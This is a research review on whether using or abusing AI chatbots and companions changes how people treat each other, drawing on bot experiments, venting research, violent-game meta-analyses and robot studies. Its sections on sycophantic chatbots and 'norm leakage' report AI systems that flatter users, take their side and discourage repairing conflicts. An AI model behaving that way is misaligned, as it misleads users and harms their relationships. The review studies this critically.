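Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, ran two preregistered experiments with 1,261 people. Each participant spent two and a half minutes working with a partner to think up a funny caption for a photo. Some believed their partner was an AI, and the rest believed it was another participant called Alex. In fact, everyone worked with GPT-4, which had slightly different instructions when it played Alex. Each participant then rated a caption by a stranger called Taylor ("Im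 bearly full!") from 1 to 10.

People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower marks, with d = 0.24 in the first experiment. In the second, d was 0.24 for marks that Taylor would supposedly see and 0.21 for marks that only the researchers would see. These effects are small. A randomly chosen person from the AI group would give a lower mark than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

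Tey and colleagues also examined how participants had talked to their partners. Participants were more demanding toward the supposed AI, treated it more as a means to an end and showed less warmth, but they were no less polite. These analyses were exploratory and don't establish that the demanding manner caused the low marks. The AI partner hadn't raised participants' standards with better jokes, since a separate sample of 946 people found captions from the two groups equally funny.

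The experiment had no group that rated Taylor's caption without first interacting with a partner. A few pleasant minutes with Alex might have left people feeling generous toward other participants, in which case the AI didn't make anyone harsher. Tey and colleagues measured the effect immediately and don't know how long it lasts. They suggest that people who have been using AI might benefit from a "cool down" period before making an important judgement about someone.

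*Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality* (Pisch, Undorf and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with a real human partner. In a laboratory, 158 people solved a complex language task with either a person or a chatbot. They then took implicit association tests, which infer attitudes from how fast people sort words, and played dictator games, in which one player decides how to split money and the other has no say. Prosociality (willingness to benefit others) fell after work with the chatbot, but only among women. Pisch and colleagues attribute this to a loss of trust in the chatbot's goodwill. Because the effect appeared in only one half of a small sample, it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. A much larger study of cooperation with bots found no sign that gender made a difference.

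### Playing against bots

That larger study was Harrell and Traeger (2025), *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*. Its 4,171 participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Participants played ten rounds with a simple program that the researchers described as either a bot or a human. They then played ten rounds with another participant.

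People who had started with a bot cooperated less with the new human partner. The odds ratio was 0.48 in the first experiment and 0.74 in the second. An odds ratio of 0.74 would lower cooperation from, for example, 60 percent of rounds to about 53 percent.

The second figure is more trustworthy. In the first experiment, people who had played a bot were more likely to suspect that their next partner was also fake, which could explain why they cooperated less. They were also paired with people from the same experimental condition, so two people who had both just faced a selfish bot could make each other less cooperative. In the second experiment, Harrell and Traeger paired people regardless of condition. The overall difference in suspicion disappeared, and the effect on cooperation was smaller but still present.

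They also measured empathy toward the first partner before play began. Participants felt less empathy for a bot, and those who felt less empathy for their first partner later cooperated less with the second. Controlling for empathy moved the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82, reducing the effect by about a third on the analysis's logarithmic scale. The experiment did not assign empathy at random, though, so people who felt more empathy for a bot may just have been kinder people.

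The program's behaviour also affected how people treated the next person. Some partners always cooperated, some always defected, some chose at random, and some played tit for tat, copying the other player's last move. In the second experiment, people whose first partner had always defected grew less cooperative with the next person over the following rounds. Those whose partner had always cooperated or had played tit for tat were more cooperative at first than those whose partner had chosen at random (odds ratios of 1.60 and 1.93, respectively), but both differences faded by the middle of the ten rounds. These effects were about as strong after a bot as after a supposed human.

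The partner that always cooperated is the closest match here to a companion that puts up with anything. Participants took advantage of it more when they knew it was a bot. But they cooperated more with the next person after playing with it than after playing with a random partner, which doesn't fit the fear that people learn from a submissive machine to exploit each other. The comparison is limited, because cooperating in a money game is very different from pleading with someone who is insulting you.

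Harrell and Traeger adjusted for how often each participant had cooperated in the first ten rounds, to isolate the effect of the partner's identity and strategy. But exploiting a bot is the closest that anyone in the game comes to mistreating it, and the adjustment removes differences in how often participants did so. The results therefore show how a bot partner affects later cooperation among people who behaved alike toward their first partner, but not whether treating a bot badly led participants to treat people worse.

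### When the AI is unfair, or agrees with everything

In some experiments, the AI is the one that behaves badly. In *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied Replika), participants received an unfair share of something from either an AI or a person. They then played a second game in which they could punish a different, selfish player at a cost to themselves. Participants were less willing to do so if the unfair share had come from an AI rather than a person.

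In the first experiment, with 499 people, 11.7 percent punished the selfish player after unfair treatment by an AI and 18.7 percent after unfair treatment by a human. Zhang and colleagues ran two more, one about a year before the release of ChatGPT and one about a year after, and both showed a gap of about ten percentage points. In the last, with 1,004 people, the unfair share was of time spent on tasks and the later game was about money, with real payments. The figures were 64 and 77 percent. (Punishment was far more common in the later experiments, which added a fair player to the second game, so the rates can't be compared with those from the first.)

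Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that people blame an AI less than a person for the same unfair decision, which leaves them with less desire to punish injustice when they next see it. This is a plausible way for interactions with AI to affect how people treat each other, but it applies to users who have been wronged, whereas an abusive user is the one doing wrong. Harrell and Traeger point out that the participants never met a neutral or generous AI for comparison. Perhaps unfair treatment by a human made people keener to punish, and unfair treatment by a machine had no effect.

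A companion that agrees with its user could do harm more directly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared people who got advice about a personal conflict from a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and takes their side, with people who got it from a less sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair the conflict, trusted the chatbot more, and said they were more likely to use it again. Its replies were less likely to mention the other person or their perspective, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may be why people were less willing to make up.

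The later measure here concerns a real relationship, so it is more relevant than a caption contest to how a user treats his wife or friends. But it records people's stated intentions rather than their actions, and the conversation was about the conflict itself. Bad advice about a quarrel changed people's views of that quarrel. The experiment did not test whether someone who is cruel to a companion in the evening is colder to a colleague the next morning, though its result could apply if he also asked the companion who was to blame for the coldness.

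### When a machine seems to have feelings

*AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) reports five preregistered studies in which people watched or read about an AI, without interacting with it, and then made a judgement or choice about humans. The AI appeared to have more emotional ability in some conditions than in others.

| People | What they saw or read about | Later measure | Result |
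|---:|---|---|---|
| 195 | A robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour | Support for giving workers meal shakes, capsule bedrooms and tracking wristbands (1 to 7) | 3.04 after dancing, 2.64 after parkour |
| 451 | The same videos, with a description that made the robot's abilities either comparable to a human's or far beyond them | Dehumanising view of people (1 to 7) | Comparable: 3.32 after dancing, 2.99 after parkour. Far beyond: 2.83 and 3.16 |
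| 651 | An AI therapist, an AI that diagnoses illness, or software that summarises surveys | Dehumanising view of people (1 to 7) | 3.12, 2.92 and 2.86 |
| 280 | AI's skill with emotions, or its limits | Choosing an Amazon gift card over a Costco one after reading about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses | 65 percent after skill, 52 percent after limits |
| 331 | A virtual assistant that adapts to customers' feelings, or one that summarises their details | Giving a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for customer service staff | 37 percent after the first kind, 50 percent after the second |

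Kim and McGill attribute the pattern to assimilation, in which people mentally group a machine that seems to have feelings with humans. Because the machine still seems less human than people do, the grouping makes people seem less human. In the gift card study, participants rated AI and a random stranger on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully mature human). Reading about AI's emotional skill raised the AI's rating from 27 to 41 and lowered the stranger's from 83 to 78.

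The reversal in the study of 451 people supports this account. When the description gave the robot X-ray and infrared vision, clearly placing it outside the human category, the dancing robot did more than the parkour robot to make people see others as human. A general dislike of advanced machines wouldn't produce that. Some of the other comparisons have no neutral baseline. The article on AI's limits, for example, told readers that machines lack human empathy and intuition, which could have raised their opinion of people. The study of 651 people had a control group, and those who read about the therapist were more dehumanising than those who read about survey software, but only by about a quarter of a point.

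Companion apps advertise that they respond to feelings, which is the quality that produced the effect. On Kim and McGill's account, the danger comes from how human the machine seems, so a devoted user would be at least as exposed as a cruel one. A user who tells his chatbot that it is only a program may even be less exposed, because he is drawing the boundary that reversed the effect. These studies therefore give a reason to worry about companions in general, but very little reason to worry more about users who abuse them.

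### Three weeks with Replika

The effects described so far all appeared within minutes. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play New York Times word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants took screenshots as proof and averaged 6.6 days a week. The preregistered analysis covered the 155 who finished.

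On average, Replika made no significant difference to loneliness or to social health, as measured by a questionnaire on topics such as friendships and belonging. The groups also did not differ in how harmful or helpful they thought their daily task had been for their social lives. Replika users reported more desire for company and support than the word-game players after one and two weeks, but not after three.

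This result fits poorly with the idea that any contact with a humanlike machine damages relations with people, but it doesn't contradict the small effects in the shorter experiments. With about 78 people in each group, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, but only about one chance in three of detecting one as small as Tey and colleagues found. Guingrich and Graziano also measured how participants felt about their social lives without asking their friends, so they could have missed people who were content with their friendships but treated their friends more harshly. They gave the Replika users no instructions about how to treat the chatbot, and their results don't separate kind users from abusive ones.

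In a mediation analysis, people who wanted more social contact at the start attributed more human traits to Replika, and people who attributed more human traits to it reported a greater impact on their social lives. In the model, each extra point of desire for contact went with 0.54 points more anthropomorphism, and each extra point of anthropomorphism went with 0.30 points more impact. The product of these two figures, 0.16, is the link through anthropomorphism. It is somewhat more than half of the total link of 0.29 between wanting contact and reporting an impact.

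Guingrich and Graziano conclude that anthropomorphism is a key mechanism by which interacting with an AI affects how users treat people. They suggest that someone who sees a mind in a chatbot uses the same mental habits as with humans, and so practises ways of interacting that can carry over to people. If they are right, abuse would be most dangerous in users who believe the companion can feel it.

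The data can't establish that seeing Replika as human caused the reported impact, because random assignment decided who used Replika but not who saw it as human. Someone who is enthusiastic about the chatbot may rate both its mind and its benefits highly. Some of the word-game players also attributed human traits to their games, and in that group each point of anthropomorphism went with 0.31 points more reported impact, almost exactly the figure for Replika. Word games seem unlikely to train social habits. The groups differed in that wanting company predicted seeing a mind in the chatbot but not in the games.

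In the mediation model, "impact" meant only how far an effect was from neutral, regardless of whether people thought it was good or bad. When Guingrich and Graziano took direction into account, people who anthropomorphised Replika more reported more positive effects on their relationships. On the separate social health scale, anthropomorphism made no detectable difference. Anyone who cites this trial as evidence that humanlike chatbots harm relationships is reversing its result, although people's own opinions of how a chatbot has affected their families are weak evidence in either direction.

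### Norm leakage

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, hypothesize that the habits people form when communicating with AI carry over into how they talk to and judge other people. This "norm leakage" would connect many of these findings. It would be the reverse of "computers are social actors", which describes people bringing manners from human life to machines.

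The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop. A chatbot answers blunt commands as readily as polite requests, never needs an apology and rarely objects, so users learn that courtesy is optional and grow terser. Training on user ratings rewards models for being agreeable, which further reduces resistance to bluntness. After enough repetition, users come to expect the same instant compliance from people and get impatient when a colleague wants a reason. Gu and colleagues expect the habit to carry over more when talking to the AI feels similar to talking to a person, and possibly more among heavy users or with very deferential systems.

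They call this a hypothesis. Most of the evidence is from short experiments, and they say that nobody knows how long the effects last or how large they are outside the laboratory. Their evidence for changes over time is a four-week study of ChatGPT users by Fang and colleagues, in which heavier users socialised less, but they note that the study had no group without AI and so can't show cause. They also allow that some people may practise patience with a chatbot, that habits formed with chatbots may not carry over to people, and that messaging apps were already making people brief and direct. Their ideas for designing chatbots to counteract the process are also untested.

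The experiments do not fit neatly under the single name "norm leakage". Norm leakage is a claim about habits, which take repetition to form, but the harsher judgements in Tey and colleagues' experiments followed less than three minutes of conversation. Kim and McGill's participants only watched or read, without practising any behaviour. Zhang and colleagues explain their result by blame, and Harrell and Traeger explain part of theirs by empathy. These could all be separate effects that happen to go in the same direction, or they could share a simpler cause, such as people being a little kinder after dealing with someone they believe is human. Gu and colleagues themselves describe several partly distinct pathways.

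Some findings count against the loop as they describe it. Tey and colleagues found people about as polite to the supposed AI as to the supposed human, although courtesy is supposed to decline first. Chatbots may also give users a reason to be nice. In Bernays and colleagues' experiment, raters judged that GPT-4o improved its public statement more for people who praised it than for people who stayed neutral. Anger also led to more improvement than neutrality, while blame made no significant difference. A user who learned from those results would conclude that showing emotion works better than staying neutral, but would have no reason to prefer cruelty to praise.

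Norm leakage is also mainly about curtness, which saves effort, while spending an evening insulting a companion does not. The part of the hypothesis that could apply to this kind of abuse is the absence of consequences, because the user can say anything and the companion will still be there the next day, often apologising. We can't infer what months of that would do from experiments involving a few minutes of work on captions or press releases.

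## What venting, violent games, robots and children's speech can tell us

Psychologists have studied several ways that people take out their anger on harmless targets. They have had insulted students hit punching bags, followed children who play violent games, and asked volunteers to give electric shocks to a robot. Some of this research covers months or years, unlike most of the chatbot experiments. But none of it is about abusing AI companions, so its value depends on how closely each activity resembles that abuse.

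### Relief or practice

*Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2024) describes two opposite ways that how a person treats an AI carries over to how they treat people. One is relief, the catharsis hypothesis with an AI as the target, in which doing something to an AI leads a person to do less of it to people afterwards. The other is practice, in which it leads them to do more of it.

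Their example is an angry user who berates a chatbot. If venting brings relief, ranting at something that answers rids him of his anger and makes him less likely to lash out at people. If venting is practice for how he treats others, the chatbot's pleasant or neutral replies teach him that insults have no consequences, and because the chatbot seems human, he eventually treats people the same way. Practice could also do good, since someone who gets used to confiding in a chatbot may open up more to friends.

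The same man might go to bed calmer every night and still be getting used to speaking cruelly. It is also possible that the abuse has neither effect.

Luria, whose work Guingrich and Graziano discuss, wants people to vent on robots, on the theory that a target that reacts gives more relief than a pillow. One of Luria's "cathartic objects" is a cushion that vibrates when someone sticks a sharp tool into it, and shakes harder with each added tool until they all fall out. Luria has also proposed a humanlike bust that reacts as if in pain when people throw knives at it, and a duck-like robot on which a child could release negative emotions.

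A companion that begs its user not to delete it already does in words what the bust would do. Luria values such a reaction because it should increase the user's relief, but on Guingrich and Graziano's account it should make the abuse stronger practice at mistreating people, because it makes the target seem more human. They advise against encouraging anyone, especially children, to mistreat AI in the hope of becoming kinder to people.

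### Hitting things while angry

The best-known test of catharsis is Bushman's punching bag experiment, reported in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002). Bushman had 600 students write a short essay on abortion, then gave them a harsh evaluation, supposedly from another participant, that included the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!" A third of the students then hit a punching bag while thinking about their critic, whose supposed photo was on a screen. Another third hit the bag while thinking about getting fit, and the rest sat quietly for two minutes.

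The students rated their anger and played a reaction-time game in which they could blast the critic with noise. Bushman combined the loudness and length of the blasts into a measure of aggression with an average of zero.

| Group | Anger (possible range 15 to 75) | Aggression |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hit the bag, thinking about the critic | 29.78 | 0.21 |
| Hit the bag, thinking about fitness | 27.32 | 0.01 |
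| Sat quietly | 26.25 | −0.21 |

The group that hit the bag while thinking about the critic was the angriest and most aggressive, although catharsis theory predicts it would be the calmest. Compared with sitting quietly, doing this raised anger by 0.31 standard deviations and aggression by 0.30, which are fairly small effects.

These results are weaker evidence that the hitting itself did harm. No group thought about the critic without hitting anything, so the experiment can't separate the effect of punching from the effect of brooding. The two groups that hit the bag differed only in what they thought about, and the brooders felt angrier even though they threw fewer punches (112 on average, against 128). Students who hit the bag while thinking about fitness did not differ significantly in anger or aggression from those who sat quietly. Bushman still concludes that hitting a bag can increase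 aggression in people who are thinking about something else, which goes beyond that result.

This suggests that the effect of abusing a companion depends on whom the user has in mind. A man who gives his chatbot his ex-wife's name and shouts at it about the divorce is doing much the same as the first group. The experiment is less informative about someone who insults a companion for fun, because every student in it had just been insulted. It also measured aggression toward the critic, whereas the worry about companions is that uninvolved people will suffer. However, Bushman cites two earlier experiments in which provoked people who dwelt on their mood were harsher toward a third person who then annoyed them slightly.

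The people taking part also differ. Only 6 percent of the men and 1 percent of the women chose the punching bag as their favourite from a list of ten activities, whereas users who berate companions have chosen to do so and may get more out of it.

More recent evidence is less dramatic. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. It measured effects with Hedges's g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. A negative value means less anger, hostility or aggression.

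| Activity | Average effect (g) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Calming activities, such as deep breathing or meditation | −0.63 | −0.82 to −0.43 |
| All activities that raise arousal, such as jogging or hitting a bag | −0.02 | −0.13 to 0.09 |
| Aggressive activities only | −0.03 | −0.12 to 0.05 |
| Punching or kicking an object | −0.13 | −0.30 to 0.03 |

The third row, the most useful here, covers aggressive activities such as kickboxing, paintball and smashing things in a rage room. Their average effect was close to zero, and the interval leaves room for only a small effect either way. This is evidence against the idea that acting aggressively brings relief, but it doesn't support the idea that it serves as practice for aggression either. Guingrich and Graziano infer from older catharsis research that bullying a chatbot would only increase aggression toward people,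 but this average doesn't support that inference.

The average for activities that raise arousal may hide effects that cancel out, since individual results ranged from a very large decrease to a very large increase. Brooding may explain some of the increases. The figure for punching or kicking objects rests on only seven effects. Calming activities worked less well on people whom the researchers had deliberately provoked, with an effect of −0.22 that just missed statistical significance.

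Very little of this research involves talking to something that replies. The closest activities on Kjærvik and Bushman's list are yelling and screaming into a pillow. An earlier review by Geen and Quanty, which Bushman summarises, may be more relevant to chatbots. It found that venting lowered people's physiological arousal only if they aimed it at the person who had provoked them, rather than a substitute, and did not expect retaliation. Venting at a companion is therefore unlikely to calm a user who is angry with his boss. If he is angry with the companion itself, perhaps because it forgot his birthday, he may well calm down, since it can't retaliate. However, Geen and Quanty concluded that venting did not make people less aggressive even when it calmed them.

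Putting anger into words can sometimes help. In *Anger is eliminated with the disposal of a paper written because of provocation*, Kanaya and Kawai (2024) insulted participants and had them write down their thoughts about it. Throwing the paper away or shredding it neutralised their anger, while keeping it did not. But participants described what had happened to them rather than attacking anyone, so the result supports writing about a grievance more than insulting a companion.

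### Why people believe that venting works

Users who say that berating a companion calms them may really feel better afterwards. *Emotional Regulation of Displaced Aggression in Provocative Situations among Junior High School Students* (2024) reports that pupils' negative emotions eased after they took out their anger on a substitute target. In one of its experiments, the improvement did not depend on how intense the aggression was. Some of the improvement may have come from the passage of time.

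People confuse feeling better with being less aggressive. For *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, Kersten and Greitemeyer (2021) surveyed regular players before and after gaming sessions for two weeks. Playing improved their mood, and those whose mood improved more were more likely to believe that violent games get rid of aggression. This held after the researchers adjusted for how aggressive the players said they felt. In the first of two studies, violent games tended to leave players feeling slightly more aggressive, and in the second, the violence of the game made no difference to how aggressive they felt.

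A user's own account is therefore good evidence of his mood but not of how he will treat his family. The same caution applies to the 2022 suggestion by Replika's co-founder that a safe outlet for anger might do users good. If a company surveyed its users and found that most feel better after a rant, it still wouldn't know how the rants affect other people.

### The dispute over violent video games

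Studies of violent games have followed players for months or years, so they are a better guide to habits than studies of a few minutes with a punching bag. *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression Over Time* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) combined 24 studies of more than 17,000 young people, lasting from three months to four years. Those who played violent games more were more physically aggressive later, after adjustment for how aggressive they had been at the start. The standardised effect was 0.113, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

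Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) are sceptical of a long-term link in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth*. Their preregistered analysis of 28 samples, with about 21,000 young people, found an average effect size of 0.059. They put Prescott and colleagues' figure at 0.078 when the estimates control for other factors.

These averages are all small and close together. If the true correlation is 0.059, then of two young people picked at random, the one who plays more violent games will also be the more aggressive one about 52 percent of the time. If the correlation is 0.113, the figure is 54 percent. With no relationship, it would be 50 percent.

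Much of the dispute is about whether an effect of this size matters or is even real. Drummond and colleagues decided in advance to treat anything below 0.10 as too small to be meaningful, partly because flaws in a study can easily produce a correlation that small. They acknowledge that the cut-off is debatable. One reviewer of their paper wanted it as low as 0.04 and another as high as 0.2.

Their stronger argument is that better studies found smaller effects. They scored each study on good practices such as preregistration, a standard measure of aggression, and violence ratings that did not come from the players. The average effect in the better studies was 0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero, though this figure comes from an exploratory analysis and deserves less weight than the overall average. Papers that cited no evidence against their own hypothesis averaged 0.114, compared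 with 0.032 for the rest.

They also found slightly smaller effects in longer studies. If violent play were practice in Guingrich and Graziano's sense, we would expect the effect to grow over time.

Preregistered studies of violent games mostly favour the sceptics. According to Drummond and colleagues, there were perhaps ten to twelve by 2020, and most found no effect. They knew of one with mixed results. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* (2019) makes the reasonable counterargument that some studies will miss an effect that is not large. Prescott and colleagues also found that the effect varied between groups. It was largest among White participants and not significant among Hispanic participants, though this variation was reliable in only one of their two statistical models.

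One experiment comes close to the design that companion research lacks. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, randomly assigned 90 adults who rarely played games to one of three groups. Over eight weeks, one group played an average of 35 hours of *Grand Theft Auto V*, which rewards players for violence. Another played an average of 32 hours of *The Sims 3*, a peaceful game about running a household, and the third played nothing. The researchers tested everyone before and after the eight weeks, and again two months later, and found no significant changes on 52 measures that included aggression, empathy and sexist attitudes.

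Kühn and colleagues call this strong evidence that violent games do not harm adults, but only 77 people finished the eight weeks. A simple comparison between groups of about 25 has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. The correlations in the two meta-analyses correspond to differences of about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Repeated testing makes an experiment more sensitive, but the researchers also corrected for 208 statistical tests, which makes it less sensitive. The experiment is good evidence against a large change but can't rule out a small one. Lengersdorff and colleagues similarly found that a few weeks of violent play did not change how inexperienced male players responded to other people's pain, as Roy and Coll (2024) describe in *Exploring the impact of violence in video games*.

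Lima and Morisseau see the history of the games debate as a reason to doubt that insulting an AI assistant makes people abusive. That history does suggest that months of pretending to hurt characters have little average effect on how people behave. But volunteers who rarely play games and have no psychological problems are very different from a man who seeks out an AI companion to humiliate. An average over thousands of teenagers could hide a rare, serious effect on people like him.

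### A companion compared with a game character

The clearest reason to think that a companion is closer to a person is that the abusive act can be the same. Typing "you're worthless, nobody else would have you" to a companion is physically the same as typing it to a girlfriend, whereas pressing a button to shoot a pedestrian in a game is nothing like shooting a real one. Lima and Morisseau note that people now talk to each other through interfaces very similar to those they use for AI, which may blur the difference between the two.

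An AI companion responds to what the user has just said, while most of a game character's lines are the same for every player. The companion can also remember last week's quarrel, and its reply may prompt the user to insult it again.

Users who insist that a companion is only software may still respond to it, without realising, as if it had a mind. Guingrich and Graziano describe an online experiment by Banks, in which 469 people read about either an AI or a human called Ray. Banks asked them directly whether Ray had a mind, and also tested this indirectly, for example by having them explain why Ray had told a white lie. People implicitly credited humanlike AIs with mental states, but their indirect answers did not correlate with their direct ones.

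On the other hand, companions lack much of what shapes how people respond to each other. The user can delete one, and it can't leave him or tell his friends. De Angeli and Brahnam, quoted by Lima and Morisseau, describe people turning chatbots into toys. Someone who provokes a companion to see what ridiculous thing it will say next is playing a game, even if the program has a name and a face.

Appearance may also matter. Guingrich and Graziano describe a study by Stein and colleagues in which 134 people were shown either a text chatbot or a robot with a woman's face. People saw more of a humanlike mind in the robot, whether its software was described as simple or complex. Results from text-only chats may therefore underestimate the effects of companions that have faces and voices.

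### What people will do to a robot

Robot experiments come closer to deliberate cruelty. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers, and the experimenter urged them on when they hesitated. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. Bartneck and colleagues repeated one version of this experiment with a robot as the victim. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports that every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40 percent in Milgram's corresponding version with a human victim.

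Participants evidently had fewer scruples about the robot, but they showed compassion for it and were uncomfortable during the experiment. In another experiment that Horstmann and colleagues describe, all participants obeyed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer, and most giggled or laughed while doing it. They may have been laughing to release tension, as in Milgram's experiments.

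These results show how people behave under instruction from an experimenter. A user alone with a companion has nobody telling him to continue, so his abuse is probably stronger evidence about him than the shocks are about Bartneck's volunteers. But users may show a similar mixture of cruelty and discomfort, like the Replika user who insulted his chatbot one day and apologised the next.

A robot's behavior can make people hesitate to switch it off. In another of Bartneck's experiments, people took three times as long to switch off a robot that had been agreeable and made intelligent suggestions during a game. Horstmann and colleagues had 85 people spend about ten minutes with a robot and then let them choose whether to switch it off. People were more likely to leave it on if it objected. Guingrich and Graziano expect the most carry-over in people who see a mind in the machine, but those people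 may also be the most reluctant to hurt it. The users at greatest risk would then be those who see a mind and are cruel anyway. The robot experiments did not follow anyone long enough to find out what happens to such users.

Bartneck and Keijsers found that onlookers consider abusing a robot as immoral as abusing a human, according to *Improving the acceptability of social robots* (Nazir, Lebrun and Li, 2023). In a review for the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, Manoli and Pauketat report that participants in the same research judged a mistreated robot that fought back to be more abusive than a mistreated human who did the same.

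In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), Yang, Li and colleagues showed 201 people videos of someone abusing a spider-like, a two-legged or a fully humanoid robot. (*Whether We Care, How We Reason* has the same number of participants and two of the same videos, so the two papers probably share data.) Viewers felt angrier about the abuse of the two more humanlike robots. Their comments about the spider-like robot focused on damage to property, while those about the humanoid focused on the abuser's character. The humanoid's video also included verbal taunts, which the descriptions of the other two don't mention, so the robot's shape may not be the only reason for the difference.

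Onlookers who believe that cruelty to a robot reveals a bad character may be wrong, so their judgements don't show that an abuser will go on to mistreat people. But seeing the abuse may affect the onlookers themselves. Nazir and colleagues point out that people who witness bullying at work or school tend to have worse mental health, and they suspect that watching someone abuse a robot could do similar harm. If so, posting screenshots of an abused companion could affect readers in a way that a private conversation would not.

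Some evidence suggests that encounters with robots affect how people treat each other. Manoli and Pauketat cite an experiment by Peter and colleagues in which people gave more to other humans after interacting with a generous robot than with a less generous one. People may have followed the robot's example. A companion that stays kind under abuse would also set a good example, even while its user practises being abusive.

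### Children and voice assistants

Children who use voice assistants provide the most direct evidence that habits of speaking to machines carry over to speaking with people. Guingrich and Graziano describe a study that used interviews and recordings to follow 18 families with a voice assistant at home for an average of 58 weeks. The study found that the aggressive tone of children's loud commands to the device often carried over into conversations with friends and family. One parent said their son would start shouting if ignored because he thought that "as Google responds to such a tone, I would too."

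Few studies of people and AI have lasted as long as this one, and it captured how children actually spoke to the device. But it had no comparison group of families without an assistant. Young children shout at their parents anyway, and a parent who has just heard a child yell at the speaker may be quick to blame the speaker for this. The children also have a different motive from abusive users. A child raises his voice to get the speaker to play a song, and keeps doing it because it works. This doesn't suggest contempt for the device, which children aged five to seven in the study believed had feelings.

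Hiniker and colleagues tested transfer more directly in 2021. A conversational agent taught 22 children aged five to ten to say a made-up word, "bungo", when they wanted it to talk faster. Most of the children later used the word with a parent, often as a joke between them. But they could tell when it was out of place, and rarely used it when a researcher they didn't know well spoke slowly. They usually waited instead.

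Guingrich and Graziano cite both studies in support of practice, along with research in which Replika users' language grew more like their chatbot's over time. That research doesn't show that users wrote differently to anyone other than Replika. If a calm companion draws its user toward its own style, it might even make an abusive user milder.

The research on children gives some reason to expect that a curt or demanding tone used with a device can carry over to people at home. This effect is closest to the everyday rudeness that Gu and colleagues describe as norm leakage. The research is weaker evidence about adults who threaten or degrade a companion, because adults have had decades longer than young children to learn how people react to being shouted at.

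## How to test whether habitual abuse changes people

To find out whether months of abusing an AI companion change how an adult treats people, researchers would have to raise or lower how much one group abuses its companions, leave a similar group alone, and compare how the two groups treat other people. No published trial appears to have done this.

Such a study would first have to find habitual abusers, who may be scarce. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report claiming that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot. But *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations and found that only 0.9 percent were rude to the AI, while 81.5 percent were merely blunt. Many people have evidently lost their temper with a chatbot once or twice without making a habit of it.

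Researchers would therefore do better to recruit through a companion app. For the first two weeks they would change nothing and count abusive messages, perhaps treating anyone who abuses the companion on four or more days as habitual. They would also record how each person treats other people, as a baseline. Many dropouts would leave during this period, before they could unbalance the groups. In Guingrich and Graziano's 21-day Replika trial, 25 of the 28 dropouts left before the day 14 survey.

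The researchers would then assign people to groups at random and measure their behaviour every month for six months, and again three months after the trial ended. The last measurement matters because a habit should outlast the trial but a bad mood would not. How the researchers change the amount of abuse determines what the study could establish.

### Asking volunteers to abuse a companion

The most direct method is to tell one group to insult and threaten a companion for ten minutes a day and another group to chat with it normally. A third group with no chatbot would show whether any difference between the first two arises because abuse makes people harsher or because friendly chat makes them kinder.

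This design measures only the effect of abuse that researchers request from willing people, who may do no more than they are asked. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day. Some volunteers don't follow instructions. Bernays and colleagues dropped 64 of their 200 participants from their main analysis because they had not asked ChatGPT for the statement the task required.

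This design is also the hardest to justify ethically. If abuse is practice for cruelty, the researchers would be training people to be cruel, and the victims could include partners and children who never agreed to take part. Researchers can't undo a habit by explaining the study afterwards, the way they can correct a deception.

A gentler version would pay habitual abusers to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Because both groups received similar requests, participants were less likely to simply report what they thought the researchers wanted. An abuse trial could likewise ask people to stop insulting their AI companion for either six months or one day. It would study habitual abusers without asking anyone to do harm, though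 the effect of stopping may not be the reverse of the effect of starting.

### Randomising how the companion replies

Researchers could instead let users behave as they like, and give one group a companion that tolerates abuse and the other a companion that objects to it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, show that such trials are feasible. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks.

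An abusive user might order the companion to stop objecting. Adjusting a model's internal activity is harder to override than giving it written instructions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used this technique in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* to make five versions of a model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. People grew most attached to the moderately warm versions. The effect of objections may also peak at a moderate strength, so a trial should include several strengths, from a mild remark to ending the conversation.

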